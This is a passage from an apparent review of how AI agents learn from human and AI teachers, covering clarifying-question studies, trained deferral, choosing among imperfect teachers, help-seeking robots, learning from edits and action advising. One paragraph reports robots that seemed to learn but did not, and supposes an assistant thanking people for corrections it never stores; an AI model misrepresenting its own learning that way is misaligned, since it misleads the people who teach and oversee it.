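| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 23.5% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

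The two GPT models mostly asked too little. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the gaps, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found most of the gaps, but almost two-thirds of its questions were wasted.

The drop in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they are. Every missing fact is essential, so a model that notices each gap 60% of the time would notice all four gaps in a task only 13% of the time. The simulated colleague also treats any question that isn't about a listed gap as irrelevant, even if a real colleague might have found it sensible. But the simulated colleague never loses patience with questions, and the models still didn't ask about most of the gaps in the programming tasks. Newer versions of all four models have since come out.

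An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most gaps, because they become visible only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could open the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Models can learn to notice gaps. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work.

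### Training a model to defer

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, trained small language models to decide when to ask and to learn from the replies. In their system, HILA, three copies of a model work on a problem over three rounds. In each round, a copy can *evaluate* (adopt an answer that another copy has proposed), *create* (write a new answer) or *defer* (ask an expert and take the expert's answer).

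The reward for each choice is the score of the resulting answer minus a penalty. Evaluating has no penalty, and deferring has a larger one than creating. Yang and colleagues tried penalties from 0.05 to 0.2 for creating and from 0.1 to 0.5 for deferring, where a correct answer scores about 1. For each of the roughly 8,000 situations used in this stage of training, they calculated the reward for every available choice, then trained the model to favour the choices with above-average rewards.

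Whenever a copy deferred, Yang and colleagues also saved the problem with the expert's worked solution. They trained the model to reproduce about 2,000 of these solutions. In most experiments, the expert was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The results below are for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Stage | GSM8K score | GSM8K deferrals | MMLU score | MMLU deferrals |
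|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.15% | 29% | 68.30% | 19% |
| Trained on when to defer | 88.38% | 26% | 70.47% | 15% |
| Also trained on the expert's solutions | 89.86% | 17% | 73.62% | 5% |

The best rival systems, which had no expert to consult, scored 84.89% on GSM8K and 69.89% on MMLU. On GSM8K, HILA was already ahead before any training, so most of its lead came from having an expert available. On MMLU, it was behind until training put it ahead. Yang and colleagues report their biggest lead on AMC, a mathematics contest, but that comparison is doubtful because HILA and its rivals seem to have been tested on different sets of problems. HILA's AMC scores are all multiples of 1/120, while its rivals' are multiples of 1/249.

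When tested without anyone to ask, the model scored 82.11% on GSM8K, up from 72.76%, and 61.58% on MMLU, up from 57.99%. These gains are the better evidence that it learned something lasting. No model in the comparisons was trained on expert solutions to randomly chosen problems, so it is unclear how much the model gained by choosing its own questions.

HILA's reward also follows the one-use rule. It subtracts the full penalty for a question from the reward for the current problem and adds nothing for what the model will learn from the answer. This discourages questions early in training, when the answers would be most useful.

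Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller study with 20 PhD students as the experts, using answers collected in advance. The students solved 97.5% of the AMC problems. HILA solved 61.67% with their help, up from 33.33% with GPT-4o as the expert. An agent that asked about every problem would have matched the students' score, so HILA lost about 36 points by relying on itself too often.

The choice of expert could also cancel the benefit of asking. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the expert, the untrained system scored 83.33% on GSM8K and 66.84% on MMLU, both below the scores of the best systems that never asked anyone.

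### Choosing among imperfect teachers

Early research on active learning mostly ignored the choice of teacher and, as Lopes and Montesano point out, assumed that labels came from a consistent, unbiased source. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, identified four unrealistic assumptions: that the teacher is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available and charges nothing or a fixed price. Their method chooses the example and the teacher together, within a budget.

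Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, set out the method's scoring rules. Let $V(x)$ be the value of a label for example $x$, which is high when the learner is uncertain about $x$ and about many examples like it. The agent picks the teacher and example with the highest score, using a different rule for each kind of teacher:

| Weakness of the teacher | Score |
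|---|---|
| Sometimes doesn't answer | chance of an answer × $V(x)$ ÷ amount already spent on this example |
| Sometimes answers wrongly | chance of a correct answer × $V(x)$ ÷ price |
| Charges more for some examples | $V(x)$ − price |

To estimate the chances, the agent first spends part of its budget on trial questions. It groups similar examples and asks about the example nearest the centre of each group. It then assumes that a teacher who ignored one question will probably ignore similar ones, which Wray and Zilberstein call a strong assumption. Donmez and Carbonell found that choosing among teachers this way beat relying on a single imperfect teacher in most of their tests.

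Scores that account for only one weakness fail when a teacher has several. Wray and Zilberstein compared an expert who always answers correctly and charges 1 with two teachers who charge 0.01. One is a bluffer who answers half the time and is right in 1% of those answers, and the other is a recluse who answers 1% of the time and is right in half of them. If every label has a value of 1, the bluffer scores 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 under the rule for teachers who may not answer, and the expert scores 1. Under the rule for teachers who may be wrong, the recluse scores 50 and the expert 1. If the agent instead multiplies the two chances before dividing by the price, the expert scores 1 and the other two score 0.5 each, so the agent correctly chooses the expert.

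Wray and Zilberstein plan a whole series of questions, tracking how many labels so far are probably right. Their planner beat the older rules with these three teachers, but it was given each teacher's true chances in advance. Even the combined score overrates the recluse, whose answers to a yes-or-no question are no better than chance and teach the agent nothing. The bluffer would be more useful, because an agent that knew he was wrong 99% of the time could believe the opposite of what he said.

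A teacher's accuracy may also depend on the question. Chakraborty's *Asking the Right Questions to the Right Users* chooses questions and teachers together because a teacher who is unreliable in general may be accurate on particular items. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* pairs a cheap, fallible teacher with a reliable, expensive one. The learner trains a second classifier to predict where the two will disagree, and reserves the expensive teacher for those cases. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* considers teachers who can decline to answer, and its method also learns from the refusals, since a bookkeeper who says she doesn't know has at least told the agent that the case is hard.

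### Planning questions alongside the work

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, treat asking and working as parts of one plan. Their agent has to learn what people value, which it can't observe, by asking teachers to compare pairs of items. A teacher with reliability $\beta$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(i) - U(j))}}$$

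where $U$ is an item's true value. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 0 answers at random, and one with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better item. Mistakes are most likely when the two items are close in value.

Under this model, a less reliable teacher can be more informative. In Freedman and colleagues' example, an agent recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, so its papers are worth 6.6 on average. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, making the second conference the better choice.

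A professor who never made mistakes would prefer application papers to benchmark papers whether application papers were worth 8 or 6, so the answer doesn't settle which conference to recommend. A professor with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would prefer application papers 82% of the time if they were worth 8 and 62% if they were worth 6, so the agent could tell the two cases apart after enough answers.

This benefit is easy to overstate. The noisy professor in the example has a $\beta$ of 0.01, so the two percentages are 50.75% and 50.25%, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of answers. The model also assumes that each answer is independent, but a real professor asked the same question twice will probably give the same answer.

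The agent tracks a range of possible values, simulates what might follow from each recommendation or question, and takes the action with the highest expected total. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a simpler forerunner that picks the teacher whose next answer would be most informative. Freedman and colleagues' version also weighs the teachers' prices and the work the agent could do instead of asking.

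Over 1,000 steps on 20 recommendation problems, an agent that kept asking questions throughout earned more than agents that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking. It asked less than they did at first. Asking early is therefore worthwhile only up to a point, because it takes time away from the job. Agents that could choose which professor to ask also did better than agents that got one at random.

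In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey at \$1.20, an antigen test at \$42 and a laboratory test at \$62. The planning agent found the best vaccine with few tests. An agent that vaccinated people at random and tested no one earned slightly more but never learned which vaccine worked best. An agent judged only on its current earnings may therefore have little reason to learn.

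Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how accurately they report it. They cite three well-known studies in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Some of those disagreements may reflect different values, but an agent estimating reliability would treat them as mistakes. They also warn that estimated reliability could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, which would lead the agent to consult some groups less. Such an error would be hard to correct, because the agent gets no new evidence about people it has stopped asking. The approach also assumes that the agent chooses teachers for the accuracy of their answers rather than for their convenience to the agent.

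### Combining answers

Even a well-chosen teacher is sometimes wrong, and an agent that stores a wrong answer will repeat it. It can reduce the risk by asking several people. Suppose three teachers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

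If three teachers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, taking the majority answer lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 20%, and the second and third answers give the agent no new information. Three bookkeepers who learned a tax rule from the same outdated memo would all make the same mistake, as might several AI teachers built on similar models.

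The agent can ask fewer questions by consulting the third teacher only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't overturn an agreement. It then asks 2.32 questions on average. At 10 minutes each, the 1.32 questions beyond the first take 13.2 minutes. They save 0.096 × 20 = 1.92 minutes each time the agent uses the answer, so by the seventh use they have saved more time than they took.

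A majority vote can be less accurate than the best teacher. If one teacher is right 95% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time. *Active Learning from Crowds* belongs to a line of work that weights teachers unequally. For independent teachers and a yes-or-no question, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the teacher is right. The 95% teacher then gets a weight of 2.9 and the other two get 0.4 each, so together they can't outvote the best teacher. In *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*, Yan, Fung and colleagues allow a teacher's expertise to vary from question to question.

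Whether several answers count as independent evidence depends on their provenance. The agent should record who gave each answer and when, what it asked them, and what they based the answer on. The record would show, for example, that three bookkeepers had relied on the same memo. If the memo turned out to be wrong, the agent could find and withdraw every lesson based on it. Withdrawing a lesson is straightforward when it is a note in an external memory, but much harder after training, because a model like HILA's has no separate entry in its weights for each of the 2,000 solutions it learned from.

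### Rating teachers without knowing the truth

To weight its teachers' answers, the agent needs to know how reliable each teacher is. It could test them with questions it already knows the answers to, but an agent in a new job has few of those. It can still learn a good deal about their reliability from how often they agree with one another.

Suppose teachers A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, with accuracies $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Let $c_{AB}$ be the share of questions on which A and B agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, $c_{AB} = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. If the teachers also do better than chance, the three equations give

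$$2p_A - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{AB} \times c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}}$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The differences between the agreement and disagreement rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $2p_A - 1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$ and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, all without the agent seeing the correct answers.

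Shared errors can badly distort this method's estimates. Suppose A and B copy the same source, which is right 70% of the time, and C works alone and is right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 66% of questions. The formula then gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 66%, so the most accurate teacher is ranked last. An agent with good provenance records could spot the copying and count A and B as one source.

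An agent can estimate its teachers' reliability while it collects answers. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* describes a method that does this with fewer than half as many questions as asking every teacher and fewer than a third as many as choosing teachers at random. Freedman and colleagues instead give every teacher the same comparison and record how often each picks the worse item. If a teacher does so with probability $P$, they estimate the teacher's reliability as $\ln(1/P - 1)$, which is 1.4 for a teacher who errs 20% of the time and 2.2 for one who errs 10% of the time.

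The agent can make the estimate only if it knows which item is worse. In simulation, the estimate had a mean squared error of 0.061, so it was typically off by about 0.25 on a scale where the best teacher scores 1. That is accurate enough to tell good teachers from bad ones but not to rank similar ones. Yan and colleagues note that answers can also be malicious, and a teacher with a good record can still lie about something important.

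### Checking an answer before relying on it

An agent can check an answer against evidence as well as against other opinions. The accounts agent could look at how the company taxed the same charge last year. If the old invoices don't match the bookkeeper's answer, either she is wrong or the rules have changed, and the agent can ask her specifically whether they have.

It can also hold the answer back until it has tested it. The agent stores the answer as provisional, uses it to predict how the next few invoices should turn out, and acts on it only if the predictions are correct. Suppose the bookkeeper's answer has a 90% chance of being right, a right answer always passes, and a wrong one passes each test by luck half the time. After three passes, the chance that the answer is right is

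$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.986$$

The agent has to keep guessing while it tests an answer. With five invoices, it uses three for testing, so only two benefit from the answer. Asking then saves about 10.4 minutes instead of the 20 it would save without testing, and the 10.4 minutes barely make up for the time the question takes. With 100 invoices, a tested answer saves about 507 minutes and an untested one 400, because testing catches most wrong answers before the agent can repeat them.

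Preferences are harder to test than tax rules, which an agent can check against old invoices. If a guest tells the greeting robot that he dislikes small talk, the robot can only watch how he reacts or ask him again.

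## Getting answers from people who are busy with other work

People with work of their own often don't reply to an agent's questions, and an interruption disrupts them more at some moments than at others. The rule for asking doesn't account for either, since it gives every interruption the same penalty and assumes that the teacher replies. An agent that learns from these people has to find out what they are willing to answer as well as what it needs to know.

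### Questions that strangers will answer

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, built an agent that asked strangers about the photographs they posted on Instagram. Its purpose was to improve a vision model that answers questions about pictures. The agent posted each question as a comment under a public photograph, and any answer it received became a label for that picture. It chose its questions to earn a high reward:

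$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{knowledge}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

$R_{\text{interaction}}$ estimates how likely people are to give a useful answer. The agent learned this estimate from its own past questions, treating those that got an answer as good examples and the rest as bad ones. $R_{\text{knowledge}}$ is the vision model's uncertainty, which is high for things it has rarely seen. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. The three questions below come from the experiment, but the numbers are invented to show how the reward works.

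| Question | Chance of an answer | Model's uncertainty | Reward if α = 0 | Reward if α = 0.5 | Reward if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Are these tools for a left-handed or right-handed person? | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| What are the light posts made of? | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The agent asks about the tools if it considers only knowledge, the shirt if it considers only replies, and the light posts if it weights the two equally. The sum is a rough guide, because it ranks the question about the tools a close second even though hardly anyone would answer it. Donmez and Carbonell's rule for teachers who may not reply multiplies the two quantities instead, which would give the light posts 0.24 and the tools 0.045.

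Krishna and colleagues ran four versions of the agent over eight months. The version that used both parts of the reward posted 236,000 questions, and the share that brought a useful answer rose from 22% to 33%. Training on about 70,000 answers raised its vision model's accuracy from 18.13% to 39.44% on a test of some 50,000 questions about social media pictures. The knowledge-only version posted 274,893 questions but got only 30,000 answers, because it had drifted towards long, hard questions that people didn't want to answer. Its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%.

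The replies-only version got the highest response rate by asking about colours and times of day, but its vision model learned little else. A fourth version used both rewards but could combine words freely, while the others chose from a range of realistic questions. It began to post nonsense, and Krishna and colleagues stopped it when its response rate fell to 6%.

The knowledge-only version ended with a response rate of 12.3%. One sentence in the paper swaps this figure with the fourth version's 6%, but two later passages attribute 12.3% to the knowledge-only version and 6% to the fourth. The numbers still don't quite fit, because 30,000 answers to 274,893 questions is a rate of 10.9%, and a rate that fell steadily to 12.3% would have averaged more than 12.3%.

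The version with both rewards improved about as much per answer as the knowledge-only version, but it did better overall because more people replied. Over time, it asked more about materials and colours and less about numbers of objects or people's reasons for doing things. When human editors reworded its questions without changing their meaning, only 37% got an answer, so the agent had already come close to the response rate that better wording alone could achieve.

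These numbers are weaker evidence of the agent's autonomy than they seem, because crowd workers vetted every question before it went online and rejected any that seemed offensive or problematic. Nobody knows how many Instagram users the agent would have upset without that screening. It also learned from single exchanges with a huge number of people, whereas an agent in an office has to go back to the same few colleagues, who will remember if it annoyed them.

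### Making a question easy to answer

A busy person is more likely to answer if the answer takes one click and helps them straight away. CML, a command-learning system that Liu and colleagues ran, works this way. Suppose its developer has taught it the command "switch off the light in X", where X is any room, and a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen". CML doesn't recognise the wording, so it finds the most similar commands it knows and asks whether the user wants to switch the kitchen light off, switch it on or change its colour.

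The user picks the first option, and that choice is the label. CML then stores "turn off the light in X" as another way to ask for the same action, so it can also handle a request to turn off the light in the bedroom. If it can't find a likely meaning for a command, it prompts the user to rephrase, because Liu and colleagues worried that a list of irrelevant options would make people lose confidence in the system.

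*Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this learning helped. Five graduate students wrote 313 commands for a program that arranges blocks and 206 for one that designs web pages. With the matching method that gained most, learning raised accuracy from 67.73% to 68.69% on the blocks (three more correct commands) and from 80.58% to 83.98% on the web pages (seven more).

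Accuracy rose more, from 82.92% to 90.24%, on three web-page actions that take the same kinds of input and differ only in what the user wants done. Mazumder and colleagues point out that few of the test commands resembled the phrasings CML had just learned. They expect more improvement where many users repeat their commands, such as a family controlling its light switches, but they didn't test this.

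*Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) gives some support for that expectation. Users built structures out of small cubes on a screen and could define new phrasings in terms of commands the system already understood. Everyone shared the definitions. After three days, 85.9% of the last 10,000 commands used language that the users had taught the system. This measures how much people used the new language, not how accurately the system understood it, but it shows that people will teach a system when doing so saves them typing later.

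Sharing lessons also spreads mistakes. CML makes each new phrasing available to every user, so if one person clicks "switch on" by accident, "turn off the light" could start switching lights on for everybody.

A list of options works only if the agent already has a good idea of what the answer might be. In *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?*, Gervits, Roque and colleagues (2021) studied what people ask when they know almost nothing about a job. Twenty-two people each steered a robot around a virtual spacecraft and had to put away six tools with made-up names. They could send questions to a "commander", played by a researcher. About half of their messages contained an open question such as "Where is that one?", while only 2.8% offered a choice of answers.

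The participants asked 760 questions, or about one a minute each, but put only 77% of the tools in the right place. The commander had nothing else to do, but a bookkeeper who had to answer a question every minute would have little time for bookkeeping. In the half of the study where the commander gave the instructions, participants who asked more about where things were also tended to do worse, perhaps because the commander often didn't know where they were.

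An agent can also suggest what to teach it next and let the teacher decide. In *Why Robots Should Be Social*, de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) had 38 people teach a robot the names of animal groups over 50 rounds. In each round, the person picked one of three animal pictures and named its group, and the robot guessed which picture they meant. For half the people, the robot first looked at the picture least like anything it had learned and said something like "I would like to learn this one".

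These people picked the robot's preferred animal 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The robot guessed right 62.6% of the time with them and 56.6% with the others. Something besides the hints probably contributed to this difference, because the robot did hardly any better with the people who followed its hints most. The participants had come to the laboratory to teach a robot, so the study doesn't show whether a busy colleague would follow a hint.

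### Asking people at work

*Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) uses CoBot, a robot that carries messages and objects around an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. CoBot has no arms, so it needs someone to press the lift buttons. Asking a person to press a button interrupts them in much the same way as asking for a label.

In a survey, fifty people predicted when they would help a robot. Their answers depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked them that week and how recently it had last asked. They also disliked being fetched unnecessarily. If the robot brought them from their office to an empty lift, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, but only 47% said so if they found somebody already there who could have helped.

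When CoBot needs someone to press a lift button, it goes to the lift first, because anyone who turns up there is about to press the button anyway. If nobody comes, it looks for help in an office, which it chooses by weighing the distance, whether the person is likely to be in and free, and how often and how recently it has asked them. It decides how long to wait at the lift using a solution to the "ski rental" problem, in which a skier has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. If fetching someone would take three minutes, CoBot waits about three minutes before it sets off, so the total delay should be at most twice what it would have been if CoBot had gone straight to an office.

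In a simulation of a floor where somebody used the lift every five minutes, this halved the number of office visits compared with going straight to the offices. When somebody used the lift every ten minutes, the reduction was 20%. An agent that needs information can use the same approach. The accounts agent could hold its question about delivery charges until the bookkeeper next opens that supplier's account and has the details in front of her.

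In the first trial in the real building, CoBot waited at the lift, and over 66 trips it found help after an average of one minute. This was much faster than the normal traffic at the lift would suggest, because people were following the robot out of interest. By the second trial, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone. The two trials used different rules for waiting, so the times aren't directly comparable. Even so, an agent that judged its colleagues' willingness to help from its first week would probably overestimate it.

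The survey recorded only what people expected to do. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) measured what people did, although in a computer game. The 140 participants played IT staff who moved between rooms to maintain computers and lost points if they were late. A delivery robot sometimes asked them to show it the way to a room. They led the robot to the right room after 29.3% of its 1,260 requests, refused 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. For the rest, they made a mistake or gave up.

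Nanavati and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of helping is

$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h + c_1 + c_2\,b + c_3\,b\,\rho$$

Here $h$ is the person's general helpfulness, $b$ is how busy they are (0 for free time, 1 for no time to spare) and $\rho$ is how often the robot has asked them in their last five encounters. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from the data. Because $\rho$ appears only multiplied by $b$, repeated requests should make no difference to people with free time and matter more the busier someone is. The results supported this. Busy people helped less, and even less if the robot kept asking, but people on a break helped about as often however many times it had asked.

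If real offices work the same way, choosing the right moment matters more than limiting the number of questions. That is very uncertain, because a helper in the game lost only a few points and a few seconds. The game also lasted for a single session of about half an hour, which is too short for people to grow tired of a robot.

Some people helped the robot only on their breaks, while others helped even when it might make them late. One said the robot should ask "employees that were responsible for the robot", and another "felt bad for him". In a second study, a robot whose model included both the person and the circumstances did 1.5 times as well as robots whose models left out one or the other. It made fewer requests and got more help.

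Part of its success came from learning who was helpful. An agent that does this at work will ask the most helpful people most of its questions, as long as they aren't too busy. This keeps the total number of questions down, but those people have to answer most of them.

### Learning from edits and corrections

An agent can learn from what people do anyway, without interrupting them. When someone rewrites an assistant's draft, the assistant can compare the two versions to see what the person preferred. Vigil, the support agent at ByteDance, already learns from the replies that analysts write for customers.

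An agent can learn from an edit that something was wrong, but it learns much less when there is no edit. The person may have been happy with the draft, or skimmed it and decided it wasn't worth fixing. Existing systems interpret silence differently. The 2019 version of CML asked after each command whether it had understood correctly and, like Vigil, treated silence as a yes, while the Instagram agent treated it as a sign that its question was bad.

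Each assumption is safe only if people would speak up when it was wrong. Someone whose kitchen light stays on will probably try again, but a support customer may give up without saying so.

Even a clear correction can mean several things. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that feedback may concern one action, a wrong guess about the person's goal, a general preference or the limits of what the agent should do. For example, an assistant books a meeting for nine o'clock and its user moves it to ten. She may have a dentist's appointment that morning, in which case the assistant has nothing to learn. It should learn something different in each case if it wrongly assumed that she wanted to finish early, if she dislikes all meetings before ten, or if she doesn't want it to book meetings without asking her.

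Repetition helps to separate a one-off change from a lasting preference. Suppose that 30% of such changes reflect a lasting preference. A user with a lasting preference would also move the next nine o'clock meeting 90% of the time, while a user who had a one-off reason would do so 10% of the time. If she moves a second meeting, the probability that the preference is lasting becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

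After a third correction, the probability that she prefers ten o'clock is about 0.97. But to learn this, the assistant has to keep booking meetings at a time she may dislike, and she has to keep correcting it. If it switches to ten after the first correction, it saves her that trouble, but it then relies on her to object if the change was a one-off. If she only slightly prefers nine, she may never mention it.

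A short question is often better. Right after a user changes a meeting the assistant booked to a later time, the assistant could ask whether she wants later meetings just this week or from now on. She is already thinking about the meeting, so the interruption is small, and the answer applies to every meeting the assistant books afterwards. If she says just this week, the assistant should store the lesson with an end date.

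Preferences that really change cause the opposite problem. If the assistant has booked forty meetings at ten o'clock without complaint and the user then moves the next three to eight o'clock, the average over all 43 will still be close to ten. The user may have a new job or a child who has started school, and the three recent changes are better evidence of what she wants now than the forty old bookings. The assistant could give recent corrections more weight, but it would then be more likely to mistake a busy week for a new routine. Mirsky and colleagues describe these problems but don't test a solution. The problems didn't arise in the simulated banking tasks, because every correction there still applied when the task came up again.

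### What teaching costs the teachers

An agent that collects training data by talking to people takes up their time. Liu and colleagues describe such data as "free", but it is free only to the agent's owner. If each of the 70,000 answers their agent received on Instagram took ten seconds, strangers gave the project about 194 hours of unpaid work. The agent posted another 166,000 questions that brought no useful answer, and some people must have spent time reading them.

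Some of the effort people put into teaching an agent is wasted. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it seem to be learning. People exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it, but this had no effect on what it did later. The same could happen in an office if an assistant thanks people for corrections that it never stores. The 20 papers came from one reading list, so they can't show how common the problem is. It would be easy to avoid by telling people what the agent changed in response to their corrections.

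Getting people's consent is harder. The agent began each question on Instagram with "We are a computer science research project", but it didn't tell people that their answers would train an AI. Krishna and colleagues told them in a private message 48 hours later, and gave an address to write to if they didn't want the project to use their answer. Stanford's ethics board approved the arrangement. Krishna and colleagues also tested having the agent identify itself as an AI, and the response rate didn't change significantly, so an agent may not lose many answers by doing this.

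People at work have less freedom to refuse an agent's requests. An Instagram user can ignore a comment from a stranger, and nearly half of the requests in the office game went unanswered. An employee may worry that ignoring an agent her manager installed will count against her. If the agent learns from her edits, she can't refuse by staying silent, because she supplies labels by doing her job. She can opt out only if her employer provides a setting for it.

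Employees who expect the agent to replace them have a good reason to teach it badly, or to fix its mistakes where it can't see them. That expectation can therefore affect what the agent learns as well as how they feel about it. A system that rates its teachers by how often they agree with each other would simply record these employees as unreliable.

Privacy is also a problem, because the agent's lessons come from other people's documents. If an assistant learns from a personnel manager's edits and shares its lessons with the whole company, it might reveal who is about to lose their job. Lessons like these should stay with the person or team they came from unless somebody has checked them. Other lessons, such as one person's phrasing for a light switch, can be shared with everyone without harm.

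Keeping good records makes privacy harder to protect. An agent's record of its sources, which lets it withdraw wrong lessons, also shows every mistake each colleague has made in front of it. A manager could use that in a performance review. An employer could restrict access to the names and delete them after a few months, but then the agent could no longer trace a bad lesson to its source. It would also struggle to remove a person's lessons on request, an option similar to one Krishna and colleagues offered Instagram users, because it couldn't tell which lessons came from that person.

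## Taking labels from other AI agents

An agent can question another AI agent at any hour without interrupting anyone. Asking takes almost no effort, so it is worthwhile whenever the teacher is even slightly less likely to be wrong than the learner. The teacher may also have information the learner can't get, because it has worked on different cases. But when answers are this easy to get, agents collect many of them, often with no person reading them, so mistakes and bad habits can spread widely before anyone notices.

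### Advice under a budget

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied this kind of teaching before language models became agents. In action advising, a teacher suggests an action, and the student takes it and learns from the result. Since 2013, many of these studies have limited the teacher to a fixed number of suggestions, called a budget, because communication and attention are limited in practice.

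İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let three agents advise one another in a game where they had to cover three landmarks on a grid. Each agent had one budget for asking for advice and another for giving it. It also scored how unfamiliar a position was to it. An agent could ask for advice if its score for its current position was above 10, and could give advice if its score for the asking agent's position was below 3.

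Here is an example exchange with invented scores. The green agent scores its position at 14, so it asks the others for help. Blue scores green's position at 6 and stays silent. Red scores it at 2, which means it knows the position well enough to advise. In one version of the method, red also checks whether the choice of move matters. It expects a reward of 3.1 from the best move and 1.6 from the worst, and the difference of 1.5 is above the threshold of 1. Red suggests moving left, and green does so. Red and green each have one fewer exchange left. Green stores the move and its result to train on later.

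The gains were modest. When the three agents had each practised on a different layout, the best version raised their final score from 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect play. When one was a novice, one halfway through training and one nearly expert, advice hardly changed it.

A student can also get good advice without learning from it. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) rewarded teachers with the team's score in a simple two-player game. The teachers learned to recommend the best move every time. Scores rose while the advice lasted, but the students played badly without it because they had never tried any other moves.

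Omidshafiei and colleagues then rewarded the teachers for signs that the student was learning. In a game where two agents had to reach opposite ends of a hallway, pairs with these teachers averaged 0.77, compared with 0.56 for pairs without advice. Three older methods that advised too often scored 0. An office agent that passes every hard case to a stronger model could also get too much advice, and have a good record without learning anything.

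Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found in the game Pac-Man that when choosing whose advice to use, it matters how much a teacher's scores vary relative to their average. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), teachers explained their suggestions. This helped most when they could give only a little advice, because each piece carried more information.

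An agent can teach another without being more skilled, as long as it is better informed. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant alongside a partner agent that knew which of two kinds of object to collect. The assistant had to work this out by watching. When the partner was penalized for each move, the pair earned 3.6 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the partner alone. In a later experiment, people replaced the AI partner and also scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it. The AI partner had therefore stood in for people during training, which took far more practice than anyone would have been willing to do.

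### Stronger models as teachers and judges

A language model can teach by supplying worked solutions or by judging the learner's attempts. In the SWE-growth experiments, the software-repair student learned only from solutions that had passed tests, so it didn't have to rely on the teacher being correct.

A judge is useful where no such test exists. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) says that language models approximate human judgements at much lower cost and higher speed. It also lists known weaknesses, such as favouring answers that are longer, appear in a certain position or resemble the judge's own.

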